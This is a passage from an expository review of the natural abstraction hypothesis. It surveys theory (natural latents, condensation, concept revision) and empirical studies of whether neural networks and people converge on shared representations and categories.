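Wentworth describes natural abstractions as approximately discrete, meaning that they form groups with small variations within each group and gaps between them. The theorems about natural latents support only the claim that variations within a group are small. Exact natural latents over the same observables are one abstraction under different labels, and approximate ones are very close together, so each set of observables has at most one tight group. For example, rounding the temperature to the nearest hundredth of a degree gives a slightly different latent from rounding it to the nearest ninetieth, and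 both are approximately natural. The gaps remain a conjecture, because no theorem establishes how far apart the groups for different sets of observables are.

### The argument from word learning

Wentworth's main evidence for the conjecture is how quickly people learn words. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, there are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte images. The word "dog" divides them into images with a dog and images without one, and the number of possible divisions is 2^(2^8,000,000). A learner who treated every division as a possible meaning of the word would need a label for practically every image. People usually need only one to five examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word.

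Wentworth and Lorell also note that people learn "dog" from different dogs and still agree on its meaning. Any candidate meaning must therefore be something people can work out from any typical sample of dogs, which is the redundancy condition. If people also want each word to convey as much as possible, its meaning will be a natural latent whenever one exists, because a natural latent is the largest redundant variable.

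The argument shows convincingly that people ignore nearly all possible meanings, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining ones have gaps between them. Suppose cups come in all sizes within some range, spread evenly, and "large" means above a certain size. A learner who starts out considering every dividing line equally likely has infinitely many candidates with no gaps between them. After seeing five random cups labelled "large" or "not large", the learner can put the line halfway between the nearest examples on either side and will, on average, misjudge only about one new cup in fourteen. Two people who learned the word this way could use it together for years without noticing that their dividing lines were slightly different.

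A reader of Wentworth and Lorell suggested that earlier learning rules out most of the candidate meanings for a new word. By the time a child hears the word "dog", the child already knows about objects, animals, heads and legs, and only has to notice a few differences between dogs and other mammals. The reader guessed that the number of candidates left at that stage is closer to 2⁸, or 256, than to the enormous numbers in the original argument. This is compatible with the discreteness claim, but it leaves open how the child acquired the earlier concepts. People might also agree on meanings because their brains are similar, so human word learning can't establish how much of the agreement comes from the world.

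### Where separate categories come from

Categories can arise when things form clusters. Suppose three cats weigh 3, 4 and 5 kilograms and three dogs weigh 20, 25 and 30. A standard clustering procedure starts with two guesses at a typical weight, assigns each animal to the nearer one, replaces each guess with the average of its group, and repeats. Even if the first guesses are 3 and 4 kilograms, the procedure soon settles on averages of 4 and 25, with the cats in one group and the dogs in the other.

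Wentworth and Lorell want to define "dog" by the general properties of dogs, but finding those properties requires knowing which animals are dogs. They use clustering to answer this worry about circularity. Clustering is circular in the same way, since cluster membership and cluster averages depend on each other. But each dependency is a separate condition, and usually only a few groupings satisfy both. Wentworth and Lorell compare choosing an abstraction to taking a book from a shelf that the environment has stocked.

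The general properties of dogs are a natural latent over large random groups of dogs. A single dog isn't enough, because it may have three legs. Whether an animal is a dog is also a natural latent, but over the properties of that animal, since its face, bark or genome would each be enough to identify it. This second latent provides a test that the clustering procedure lacks. The procedure would also divide animals whose weights were spread evenly from 3 to 30 kilograms into two groups, but nobody could then tell an animal's group from its bark.

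Even real dogs pass this test only approximately. A terrier's face predicts a higher bark than a mastiff's face does, so knowing that an animal is a dog doesn't make its face and bark independent. Knowing the breed removes more of the dependence, which is one reason to expect categories within categories.

Interactions between the parts of a physical system can also produce categories. In the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, tiny magnets on a grid point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. Distant regions are independent and the natural latent is empty if this tendency is weak, but if it is strong, most of the magnets line up, and the direction they share is a natural latent with two values. Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change in which variables are natural latents. When a gas freezes, for instance, the position and shape of the solid become natural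 latents.

This suggests an account of solid objects. At any moment, you can tell from the position and orientation of one part of a wooden chair where the other parts are. Over time, the chair's shape stays the same while its position changes. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the chair is a single thing because it has both natural latents, one across space and one across time. The more either fails, for instance when the chair breaks, the less useful it is to treat the chair as one object. A kettle with a hinged lid is a slightly harder case, because the lid is part of the kettle but can move separately.

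An object's edges can be found in a similar way. In another of their examples, two cylinders of gas have pistons that push against each other. The pressure is the same in both, so it is a natural latent across the pair. But each cylinder may have its own temperature, which is a natural latent only within that cylinder. Someone who didn't know about the wall between the cylinders could find it by checking where the temperature stops being shared.

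### A container with two sides

Some categories exist because one feature of a system changes much more slowly than the rest. Wentworth and Lorell call this timescale separation. They expect the slow feature to be an approximate natural latent between an earlier state and a later one, if enough time passes between them to scramble everything else.

This example is not theirs. A particle moves around in a container with a wall across the middle that has a tiny hole in it. At each step the particle has a probability of 0.0001 of changing sides. It moves so quickly within each side that after about ten steps its position gives no information about where in that side it was before. Let X₁ be its exact position now, X₂ its exact position T steps later, and Λ the side it is on now, with both sides equally likely.

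X₁ reveals Λ exactly. Someone who sees only X₂ will guess wrongly if the particle has crossed the wall an odd number of times, which has probability

q = ½ · (1 − (1 − 2 × 0.0001)^T).

The redundancy error is therefore −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q). When T is much larger than ten, the mediation error is close to zero, because someone who knows the starting side learns almost nothing more about X₂ from the exact starting position. An empty latent has no redundancy error, but its mediation error equals all the information X₁ and X₂ share.

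| Steps | Chance of being on the other side | Redundancy error of "left or right" | Mediation error of an empty latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.44 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 10,000 | 43% | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

"Left or right" is a good category over 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps it is useless, and the empty latent is nearly perfect. At 1,000 steps neither works well. "Left or right" also fails over one or two steps, because it leaves out the particle's exact position, which still helps to predict where the particle will be next.

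The container is the same in every row, so whether it has two categories or none depends on the time span the theorist considers. In the kitchen, for example, "hot water" is a good category for the next minute but a poor one for tomorrow.

A wall that is harder to cross makes the category last longer. If the chance of crossing were 10⁻¹² per step, the error over 100 steps would be a few billionths of a bit. An exact length, by contrast, has an error of about half a bit even with very precise measurements.

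### Which properties to compare

Clustering requires a list of properties as well as a list of things. One reader objected that Wentworth and Lorell had merely moved the problem, because people know to look at fur, barks and genomes only if they already understand what dogs are like. Wentworth and Lorell concede that this is a separate problem from circularity. They propose looking for clusters that stay the same under many different choices of properties. Dogs seem to qualify, since sorting animals by genome gives much the same groups as sorting them by appearance. This helps less with "tea", because some people sort drinks by the plant they come from and others by how they are prepared, and these methods classify camomile differently.

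An agent's senses also limit the properties it can compare. Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any abstraction a system forms, we could probably build a second system with different senses that doesn't form it. A system that can't detect blue light, for example, may never form the concept "blue". This is compatible with Wentworth's claim if he means only that minds draw on a common pool of abstractions, but an agent's preferences still have to be about the abstractions it has.

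### Too many abstractions

A natural latent need not be useful. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two people making pictures out of random green and purple lines. The second person copies the green lines from the first picture and adds new purple ones. The green lines are then an exact natural latent over the two pictures, though hardly anyone has a reason to remember them. Another reader commented that the lines would be worth remembering if many artists copied them and business owners liked to hang the results on their walls, because a visitor who saw the lines in a house could then learn something about its owner.

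A collection of 20 dogs has more than a million subsets, and the dogs in each subset may share something beyond being dogs. Grey dogs with three legs, for example, share the latent "dog, grey, three-legged". No mind can store all of these combinations, so, as a reader pointed out, the theory needs a rule for which ones to keep. One plausible rule is to drop any latent that adds nothing to those already stored. Somebody who has the concepts "dog", "grey" and "three-legged" gains little from a fourth concept that combines them, but "dog" adds a great deal to "four-legged" and "furry".

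"Tree" fails the test for a natural latent over individual trees, though it seems worth keeping as a concept. Two firs share many features that an acacia lacks, so knowing that both are trees doesn't make them independent. The reader who discussed the copied green lines proposed building concepts in levels. "Fir" would be a natural latent over firs, "acacia" over acacias, and "tree" over firs, acacias and the other kinds of tree. This would explain why people have both general and specific concepts, but it would also add many more latents to the list.

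Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, thinks that the number of similar abstractions undermines one of the main uses of the hypothesis. If "human values" were a natural abstraction, an AI system that understood people would share their concept of human values, and its designers would only have to make that concept the system's goal. Steiner objects that people use the name for many different concepts. "What someone wants" can refer to what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would want after more thought, and each is useful for predicting some behaviour. If one of these concepts is natural, probably most of them are, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would still rule out most concepts, but the designers would have to choose very carefully among the rest.

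*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that the most natural are those that efficient learning methods favour most strongly. It tentatively suggests that for human values this would be a minimal latent containing what the variants have in common. One commenter asked what anybody could do with such a minimal concept. The question seems fair, because people usually disagree about exactly the cases where the variants differ. For example, knowing what all the uses of "tea" have in common does not settle whether camomile counts. The reply also weakens the discreteness claim, because if naturalness is a matter of degree, there may be no clear boundary around the pool of natural abstractions.

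Steiner's second objection, in *Take 5*, is that learners are lazy. Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, so once the network can solve a problem one way, training does little to make it learn another. Two learners might therefore take different abstractions from the same pool and never acquire each other's. The objection is more serious the more good ways there are to solve each problem.

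### The number three

One reader raised a harder case against Wentworth's definitions: a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. If the observables are the separate objects, the number three is not at all redundant, because leaving out any one object makes it impossible to be sure of the count. Information that only the whole collection contains is called synergistic.

Changing the observables helps in some cases. If the observables are several photographs of the floor, each shows three things, so the count is redundant over the photographs. At breakfast, it may be possible to infer from the number of cups, plates or chairs alone that three people are expected, which makes the number of people an approximate natural latent over the three collections. But to count the cups, somebody must already have divided what is on the table into separate cups. Changing the observables also doesn't explain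 how people can count a rug, a sweater and a bottle as three when no common cause connects the count to anything else.

Ordinary objects have a milder form of the same problem. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell noted that any one atom in a dog could be in the same state if it belonged to a cat or an elephant. Larger chunks usually contain enough information to identify the animal, and so do fragments of DNA, but a precisely built machine might have no small part that shows what the whole does. The reader suggested comparing the object at different times, since each frame of a film shows the whole dog, but found this unsatisfying because many concepts seem to be about how parts work together.

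Wentworth agreed that the problem was open. He would like to show that if most random samples of 2 percent of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog, then "dog" has properties similar to those of a natural latent. The obvious version of this claim is false, because information can be encoded so that any 2 percent of the parts together reveal it but no single part reveals anything. Such a code requires each part to hold an enormous amount of information, so the claim might be true if that amount were limited. This fix would work for dogs but not for the number three, because seeing two of the three things on the floor is not enough to know the count.

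### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many latents at once. *Condensation*, a 2025 review by Abram Demski, explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the pile small. Two questions about different uses of the same mathematics should share a notebook on that mathematics, because the clerk would otherwise carry the same material twice for a visitor who asked both.

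In the mathematical version, the answers are observables X₁, …, X_n and the notebooks are latents. For each set A of observables there is a latent Λ_A, which may be empty, and everything needed to reconstruct an observable must be in the latents that cover it. The cost of a question about a set B is

χ(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents that cover A and more),

where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The cost can never be less than H(X_B), the information in the answer. If the two are equal for every B, the condensation is perfect.

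Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) has a small example. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then chosen independently, each "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic contains 1 bit, and each word adds 1 bit to it. The costs depend on where one stores the topic:

| Question | Information in the answer | Each word stored separately | Topic stored once for all three words | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only |
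|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

All figures are in bits. Only the arrangement with a single topic for all three words is perfect. The others repeat the topic, and the excess bits show which questions are affected. A separate latent for "grey three-legged dog" would usually be wasteful in the same way, so condensation gives a rule for leaving out most combinations.

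Eisenstat's main theorem is about two agents who condense the same observables. If both condensations are perfect, then for every set A of observables, the latents that cover all of A in one agent's condensation determine the corresponding latents in the other's. The agents may distribute the information differently among these latents, but they agree on the total. With only two observables, the latents covering both form a natural latent, and the theorem reduces to the earlier result that natural latents determine each other. An approximate version allows some information to leak into neighbouring latents.

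However, perfect condensation is not always possible. It fails when the three observables are two fair coins and a record of whether they match. Each observable contains 1 bit, and any two contain 2 bits, as do all three together. The latents used to answer a question about the first coin must contain 1 bit in total, so the other bit must be in latents that don't cover that coin. None of it can be in a latent that covers only one observable, because the other two observables already account for both bits. The latent that covers just the second coin and the record must therefore contain 1 bit. By the same argument, the latent for each of the other two pairs must also contain 1 bit, so perfect condensation would need three bits, but the observables contain only two. The same kind of synergistic information makes the number three difficult, and condensation does not remove that difficulty.

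Even without synergy, a perfect condensation requires every observable to reveal all the latents that cover it, and ordinary noise prevents this. Eisenstat's *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) therefore introduces "almost perfect" condensations, in which recovering a latent takes a large enough sample of the observables. If two such condensations are well separated, their latents match one to one. A condensation is well separated if, for any two of its latents that cover more than one observable, at least one covers a substantial number of observables that the other does not. The matching theorem assumes these gaps between latents, which is close to assuming the discreteness claim, and does not explain where the gaps come from.

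Without the assumption, each latent in one condensation still follows from a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat illustrates this with a random walk, in which a point moves up or down at each moment. One agent might summarise the walk by its position at certain times, and another by its position at slightly different times. The summaries have no positions in common, but each position in one can be estimated from a few positions in the other. This is a much weaker kind of agreement for somebody who wants a single shared list of things to prefer.

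The gaps are easiest to find when things come in very different sizes. You can work out roughly where a tree stands without seeing a small branch, but not without seeing one that makes up half the tree. The Ising model lacks this separation of sizes at exactly the strength where the magnets begin to line up, because large regions of aligned magnets contain smaller regions of similar shape, which contain even smaller ones. Eisenstat considers it a good test of the theory. It also seems a likely place for the discreteness claim to fail.

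Condensation has practical limits too. It ignores the computation needed to get answers from the notebooks, and Demski finds some of its rules artificial. If visitors could ask only one question at a time, the clerks could store each answer separately and would have no reason to form shared concepts. The theory also doesn't include a method for finding a good condensation or choosing the observables. When Kirchner used word positions in the openings of children's stories as the observables, shared patterns such as "once upon a time there was a" improved the score, but nothing helped much when the positions came from random web passages. Kirchner had not yet tested whether two good condensations agree in practice.

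### Concepts whose boundaries move

Concepts can change because the world does. Minivans and pickup trucks form separate clusters today, but manufacturers could fill the gap by building vehicles halfway between them. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about laws, which people can change only by changing the behavior of many police officers and courts. An observer can't move such a boundary just by looking at the same facts differently, so the gaps between abstractions may be real even though they can change.

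People can also learn more about a concept without changing it. When they looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they went on calling the same plants trees. Wentworth takes this as evidence that a word points to a cluster, and that people can use the word before they know most of what its members have in common.

The difficult cases are those where new knowledge changes the concept itself. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compares ten mathematical frameworks by how well they support thirteen things people do with concepts. None supports all thirteen without additions. Information theory, the basis of both natural latents and condensation, supports abstraction and communication well, but supports revising a concept only indirectly. It does not naturally support combining concepts or drawing inferences from them.

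*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) makes revision central. Its theory needs no probabilities, so it avoids the question of whose probabilities to use. It represents an agent's whole experience as a string of bits I and measures information by K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. Concepts are parts of the experience, and a program of negligible length must be able to recover any one of them from the others and the whole. For two concepts A and B, this means that each of I, A and B can be recovered from the other two.

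Many divisions pass this test, so Hu also measures the "excess information", which for two parts is

K(A) + K(B) − K(I).

Suppose a diary contains 1,000 bits about drinks and 1,000 unrelated bits about the weather. Dividing it by subject has no excess, since 1,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 0. Dividing it into mornings and evenings has an excess of 300 bits if both halves depend on the same 300 bits about how the writer likes tea. A low excess is not enough to determine the division, because leaving the diary in one piece has no excess either. Something else has to start the division, and Hu uses small "seeds", such as a few examples of each concept.

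The concepts then grow by competing for new or disputed parts of the experience. Each part goes to the concept that gives the shortest description of it. On this account, it made sense to group Pluto with the planets while astronomers knew of nothing else like it. After they found many similar bodies beyond Neptune, Pluto could be described more briefly as one of those. The ancient Greeks at first had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, but describing both as one object, Venus, is shorter than describing them as two.

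Such changes are compatible with the discreteness claim if astronomers are moving from one natural abstraction to another. A boundary that shifted by tiny amounts as evidence accumulated would be harder to reconcile with the claim. Hu's procedure allows both kinds of change. The procedure also depends on K(x), which no program can calculate in general. A real learner therefore has to rely on some method of compression, and learners with different methods may draw different boundaries.

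Hu's idea of seeds is another explanation of why a few examples are enough to teach a word. The speaker sends a seed, and the listener grows the concept from it using their own experience. A shorter message leaves the listener with more computation to do. The method works only if both have similar experience. An English speaker can teach a Chinese speaker the word "horse" with a one-line translation. To explain it to somebody from a place without horses, the speaker has to describe the animal's anatomy and behaviour, and how it differs from the animals they know.

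## Checking whether different minds divide the world alike

The English and Chinese speakers have similar brains and similar experience of horses, but the convergence claim covers many more kinds of mind. The theorems about natural latents and condensation guarantee agreement only between agents that meet certain conditions, so finding out whether actual minds end up with the same objects largely requires experiments.

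### What a test has to measure

Most of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks, because researchers can look inside them. A network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Similar inputs usually get similar vectors. Researchers can compare the geometry of two networks, meaning how each network's vectors for the same inputs lie relative to one another. They can also look for single concepts that both networks represent, for example by finding a feature in each that responds to percentage signs. Or they can compare category boundaries by checking whether both networks sort things into the same groups.

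Only category boundaries directly show whether two minds have the same list of objects. Suppose two people arrange ten cups of tea by strength and agree exactly on the order and the spacing. One calls the three strongest cups "strong", and the other calls the six strongest "strong". Their geometry is identical, but "strong tea" means something different to each. Two other people might space the cups quite differently and still draw the line in the same place.

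Even within geometry, whether two networks agree depends on the measure, so a claim that they "converge" means little without a stated criterion. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes what two networks share as the full set of agreement criteria they meet. For a linear autoencoder, a very simple kind of network, the training procedure determines whether the distances between vectors agree from one run to the next.

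"Many minds" is vague too. Harwood asked when two systems with different abstractions would refute the hypothesis. In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth said that the systems must live in mostly the same environment but may differ in their goals, physical limits and training pressures. He would count the failure of such systems to converge as one of the clearest refutations. He added that the systems must need fairly general abilities and actually acquire them. A narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions, but even then he doesn't expect different systems to use a continuum of abstractions.

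Two networks may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. Language models learn from much of the same internet text, so two of them might place tea close to biscuits because British writers often mention them together. A good test has to separate agreement that comes from shared training data from agreement that comes from the structure of the world, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

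### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that physical things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. The hypothesis resembles the convergence part of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, but it concerns whole representations rather than individual concepts.

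Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe the main test. Huh and his co-authors took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, and gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model. For each item i, they found its k nearest neighbours in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and calculated the average share that the two sets had in common:

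score = (1/n) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The measurement uses k = 10. Koepke and colleagues repeated it with one pair of networks and got a score of 0.135, so the networks shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Unrelated networks would share about one in a hundred. In the 2024 results, better language models agreed more with vision networks, which looked like convergence.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger networks can look more alike when they aren't. Vectors with thousands of entries, compared over only about a thousand items, can seem similar by chance under many common measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks have more layers.

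To correct for both, the authors shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeat the whole calculation many times. This gives a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. If the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One measure of overall geometry, centred kernel alignment (CKA), correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and at 0.45 after it. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, and named this narrower claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

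The correction doesn't remove agreement that comes from how people build the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that training made them less alike by CKA, which was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Chance can inflate CKA, so the exact figures need some caution, but a researcher who skipped the untrained models could easily have taken 0.612 as a sign of learning. The study attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and data.

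*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that alignment scores may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that even a real correlation doesn't establish what a vector represents. Shuffling the captions deals fairly well with accidental correlations, but it doesn't show what the vectors represent. Two networks could give neighbouring vectors to all pictures of kettles because they recognise kettles or because they recognise kitchens. The paper recommends studying how a network uses its representations to perform tasks.

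### More pictures and finer distinctions

A collection of 1,024 pictures is sparse. If it contains only a few cars, every network will put them together, because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Scores for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew in the same way, so having more items doesn't by itself explain the fall.

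Given a car, the vision network may now find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Both are sensible neighbours. The agreement returns if k, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion to the collection. When k is a hundredth of the collection, or 150,000 out of 15 million, the score is about the same as in the small test. The small test used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about a hundredth, so the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is fairly coarse.

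Koepke and colleagues then examined ImageNet, a large set of photographs that people have sorted into classes. They measured how well networks agree on the order of all the distances between photographs. Agreement between a vision network and a language model was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision networks. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but made little difference beyond that. When the researchers replaced each class with its average position, vision-language agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks.

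This result is encouraging for a theory of everyday objects, which needs agreement on categories such as kettles and dogs more than on how to order two thousand photographs of dogs. But the test still measures geometry, and people supplied the ImageNet classes, so the result doesn't establish that either network would have drawn the same boundaries without those classes.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two questions that earlier work had mixed together: which items a network links, and how far apart it puts them. For links over the whole collection they use a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins every item to every other, directly or through others. Two networks agree to the extent that their trees contain the same links. To bring in distances, the authors multiply each shared link by

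exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / τ ),

where D_A and D_B are the lengths of the link in the two networks, after rescaling, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. If one network makes a link twice as long as the other does, the link counts for half at τ = 1 and for practically nothing at τ = 0.01.

Networks agreed on links well above chance, both between close neighbours and across the whole tree, and more capable models generally agreed more. Under stricter distance requirements, agreement fell and the advantage of more capable models shrank.

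Categories can depend on the lengths of links as well as on which items are linked. A standard way to get clusters from a minimum spanning tree is to cut its longest links and treat each remaining piece as a cluster. Two networks with the same tree would therefore produce different clusters if different links were longest. Small differences in length would do no harm, but the measure used by You and colleagues doesn't take into account where the cuts would fall.

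### Translation without a dictionary

A more demanding test of geometry is to translate one network's vectors into another's without any examples of matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn passages of text into vectors. For each pair of models, they gave the translator a million vectors from each, with no passage represented in both sets.

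The translator maps both sets of vectors into a common space and out again. Its training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real vectors of the target model, that return to their starting point when translated back, and that preserve the similarities among the original vectors. The translator can use only the overall shapes of the two clouds of vectors. If the clouds were perfect spheres, nothing would determine how to rotate one to fit the other.

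Jha and colleagues tested the translators on batches of 8,192 new passages. For models built on different base networks, the translated vector was closest to the correct target in 82 to 100 percent of cases. Some pairs that shared a base network had perfect scores, but their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.

| Test material, different base networks | Correct target closest |
|---|---|
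| New passages of the same kind | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, which learned partly from images | 0–72% |

The method also failed in some training runs, so the researchers trained it several times and kept the best run. For one pair of models, accuracy was 81 percent with 50,000 vectors from the first model but 1 percent with 10,000.

The results for ordinary text are impressive, and hard to explain unless the models have arranged their vectors in very similar ways. But all the models learned from human writing, and translation became much worse on medical records and with CLIP. The results also don't show that the models have the same categories, because translation could work by matching the overall shape of two sets of vectors even if neither set were divided into categories.

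Successfully translating whole vectors is also different from showing that one agent's natural latent is a function of another's, which is the result of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. A vector may contain all the information needed to recover a concept without containing the concept as a separate part.

### A list of concepts inside one network

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for separate concepts in a neural network. This is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's vectors as sums of a few features from a long list. A feature may respond to percentage signs, for instance, or to adverbs such as "often". If networks contained a definite set of concepts, one might hope that every sparse autoencoder would find the same ones.

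*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether autoencoders trained on the same network learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting values. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 features. They matched the features one to one to make the average similarity as high as possible, and counted a feature as shared if two ways of matching gave it the same partner and both gave a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

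By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features. For about 131,000 features from a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one run. A feature for adverbs of frequency had a partner with a similarity of 0.97, while the best partner for a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations had a similarity of only 0.10. Many of the unmatched features had meanings just as easy to describe as those of the matched features, so a single run misses real regularities in the text.

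The overlap rises with longer training and falls as the list of features grows. Earlier studies, which used a different kind of autoencoder and fewer features, found that more than 90 percent of features in GPT-2 were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the network actually uses.

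This test of single concepts compares two measurements of the same mind, so it can't refute convergence between minds. But its result makes comparisons between minds hard to interpret, because autoencoders trained on two networks may find different features even when the networks are alike.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the vectors and to predict text. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details. As groups, however, they tend to cover the same low-dimensional regions in every run, even though the individual features differ. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

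This gives some support to the claim that networks contain stable structure, but less to Wentworth's claim that concepts are discrete. If only the region is reproducible, there may be a continuous range of equally good ways to place the axes, with no gap between one candidate concept and the next. Wentworth could answer that autoencoders are trained to find features that are rarely active together, whereas natural latents have to satisfy mediation and redundancy. Those conditions might pick out particular axes within the region, but neither study tests whether they do.

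### How far people agree

Human beings have similar brains and grow up in similar environments, so the hypothesis should hold among them. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts in 100 to 150 characters each. They used a language model to turn the definitions into vectors and compared the people with one another. The model was only a measuring instrument, so the study didn't test whether people and models share concepts.

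The authors define the sharedness of a concept as

1 − average of (1 − c) / 2,

where c is the cosine similarity of two people's definitions. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated, so unrelated definitions would score 0.5. The results were:

| Domain | General | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Plant 0.787 | Flower 0.814 | Rose 0.846 |
| Artefact | Clothing 0.809 | Jacket 0.847 | Blazer 0.833 |
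| Social | Game 0.789 | Board game 0.815 | Chess 0.822 |

These differences are larger than they look. The sharedness of 0.787 for "plant" corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.57, so two people's definitions of "plant" were, on average, slightly less alike than a definition of "rose" and a definition of "flower" (0.596). The study also found no greater agreement about natural kinds, although some philosophers expect it because nature draws their boundaries. This is weak evidence because each cell had only one concept, and Wentworth's hypothesis doesn't require greater agreement about natural kinds, since he expects jackets to be natural abstractions too.

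People who define a word differently may still apply it to the same things. In a second task, the participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of each concept, such as a tall oak in a wild forest or a small potted orchid for "plant". On one question about clothing, 114 out of 115 people made the same choice, while on one about jackets they split 58 to 60. Predictions based on a person's own definition were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions based on another participant's definition were right 60.6 percent of the time, so the personal part of a definition improved accuracy only a little.

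This comes closer to category boundaries, but an oak and an orchid are both plants, so the choice is about which is more typical. On the boundaries themselves, Durstewitz and Buehler cite older experiments, going back to Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978, which found low agreement between people about what falls under a concept. They add that people are mostly unaware of the disagreement and assume that others mean the same thing they do.

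A supporter of natural abstractions can accept such disagreements if they mainly concern borderline cases. Nearly everybody agrees that a kettle is not a plant. But the disagreements make it hard to claim that a word picks out exactly one abstraction, and they arise even between very similar minds.

### A theorem about models of the world

Cifuentes (2026) takes a theoretical approach in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. A transducer is a model with hidden states that receives actions and produces observations. One agent might model a lamp with two states, on and off, and expect the button to switch between them. Another might use four states because it also tracks whether the lamp has come on an odd or even number of times. The two models make the same predictions, and merging the second agent's states in pairs gives the first agent's model.

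Earlier work had shown that some kinds of transducer always have a unique smallest version, to which every other model with the same predictions reduces. One is the predictive transducer, whose hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past actions and observations reveal. Its smallest version groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions. Another is the linear transducer, whose states are vectors and whose smallest version is unique except for a change of coordinates. Ordinary transducers need not have a unique smallest version.

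Real agents have slightly different experiences, so their predictions won't match exactly. Cifuentes proved that if a finite linear transducer can describe the environment, all the smallest linear models of sufficiently similar predictions map onto a common model, with an error proportional to the difference in predictions. Predictive transducers have a similar guarantee under mild conditions, but for ordinary transducers the guarantee fails even in some simple environments.

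These guarantees are consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's example of the broken channel. In that example, the difference in bits between Alice's and Bob's predictions is small relative to the length of the message, but Cifuentes compares the probabilities the two agents assign to the observations, and those are far apart.

The linear result concerns the geometry of vectors, which a change of coordinates can stretch and turn. The predictive result is closer to what a shared list of contexts would need, because it determines which histories an agent treats as the same. Still, these groups of histories may be far too fine to be useful. When someone flips a coin of unknown bias, each count of heads and tails leads to slightly different predictions, so the number of groups grows without limit. The theorem helps explain neural networks only if they contain the right kind of transducer. Experiments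 have found some evidence of predictive transducers, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear ones.

### Similar minds or a shared world

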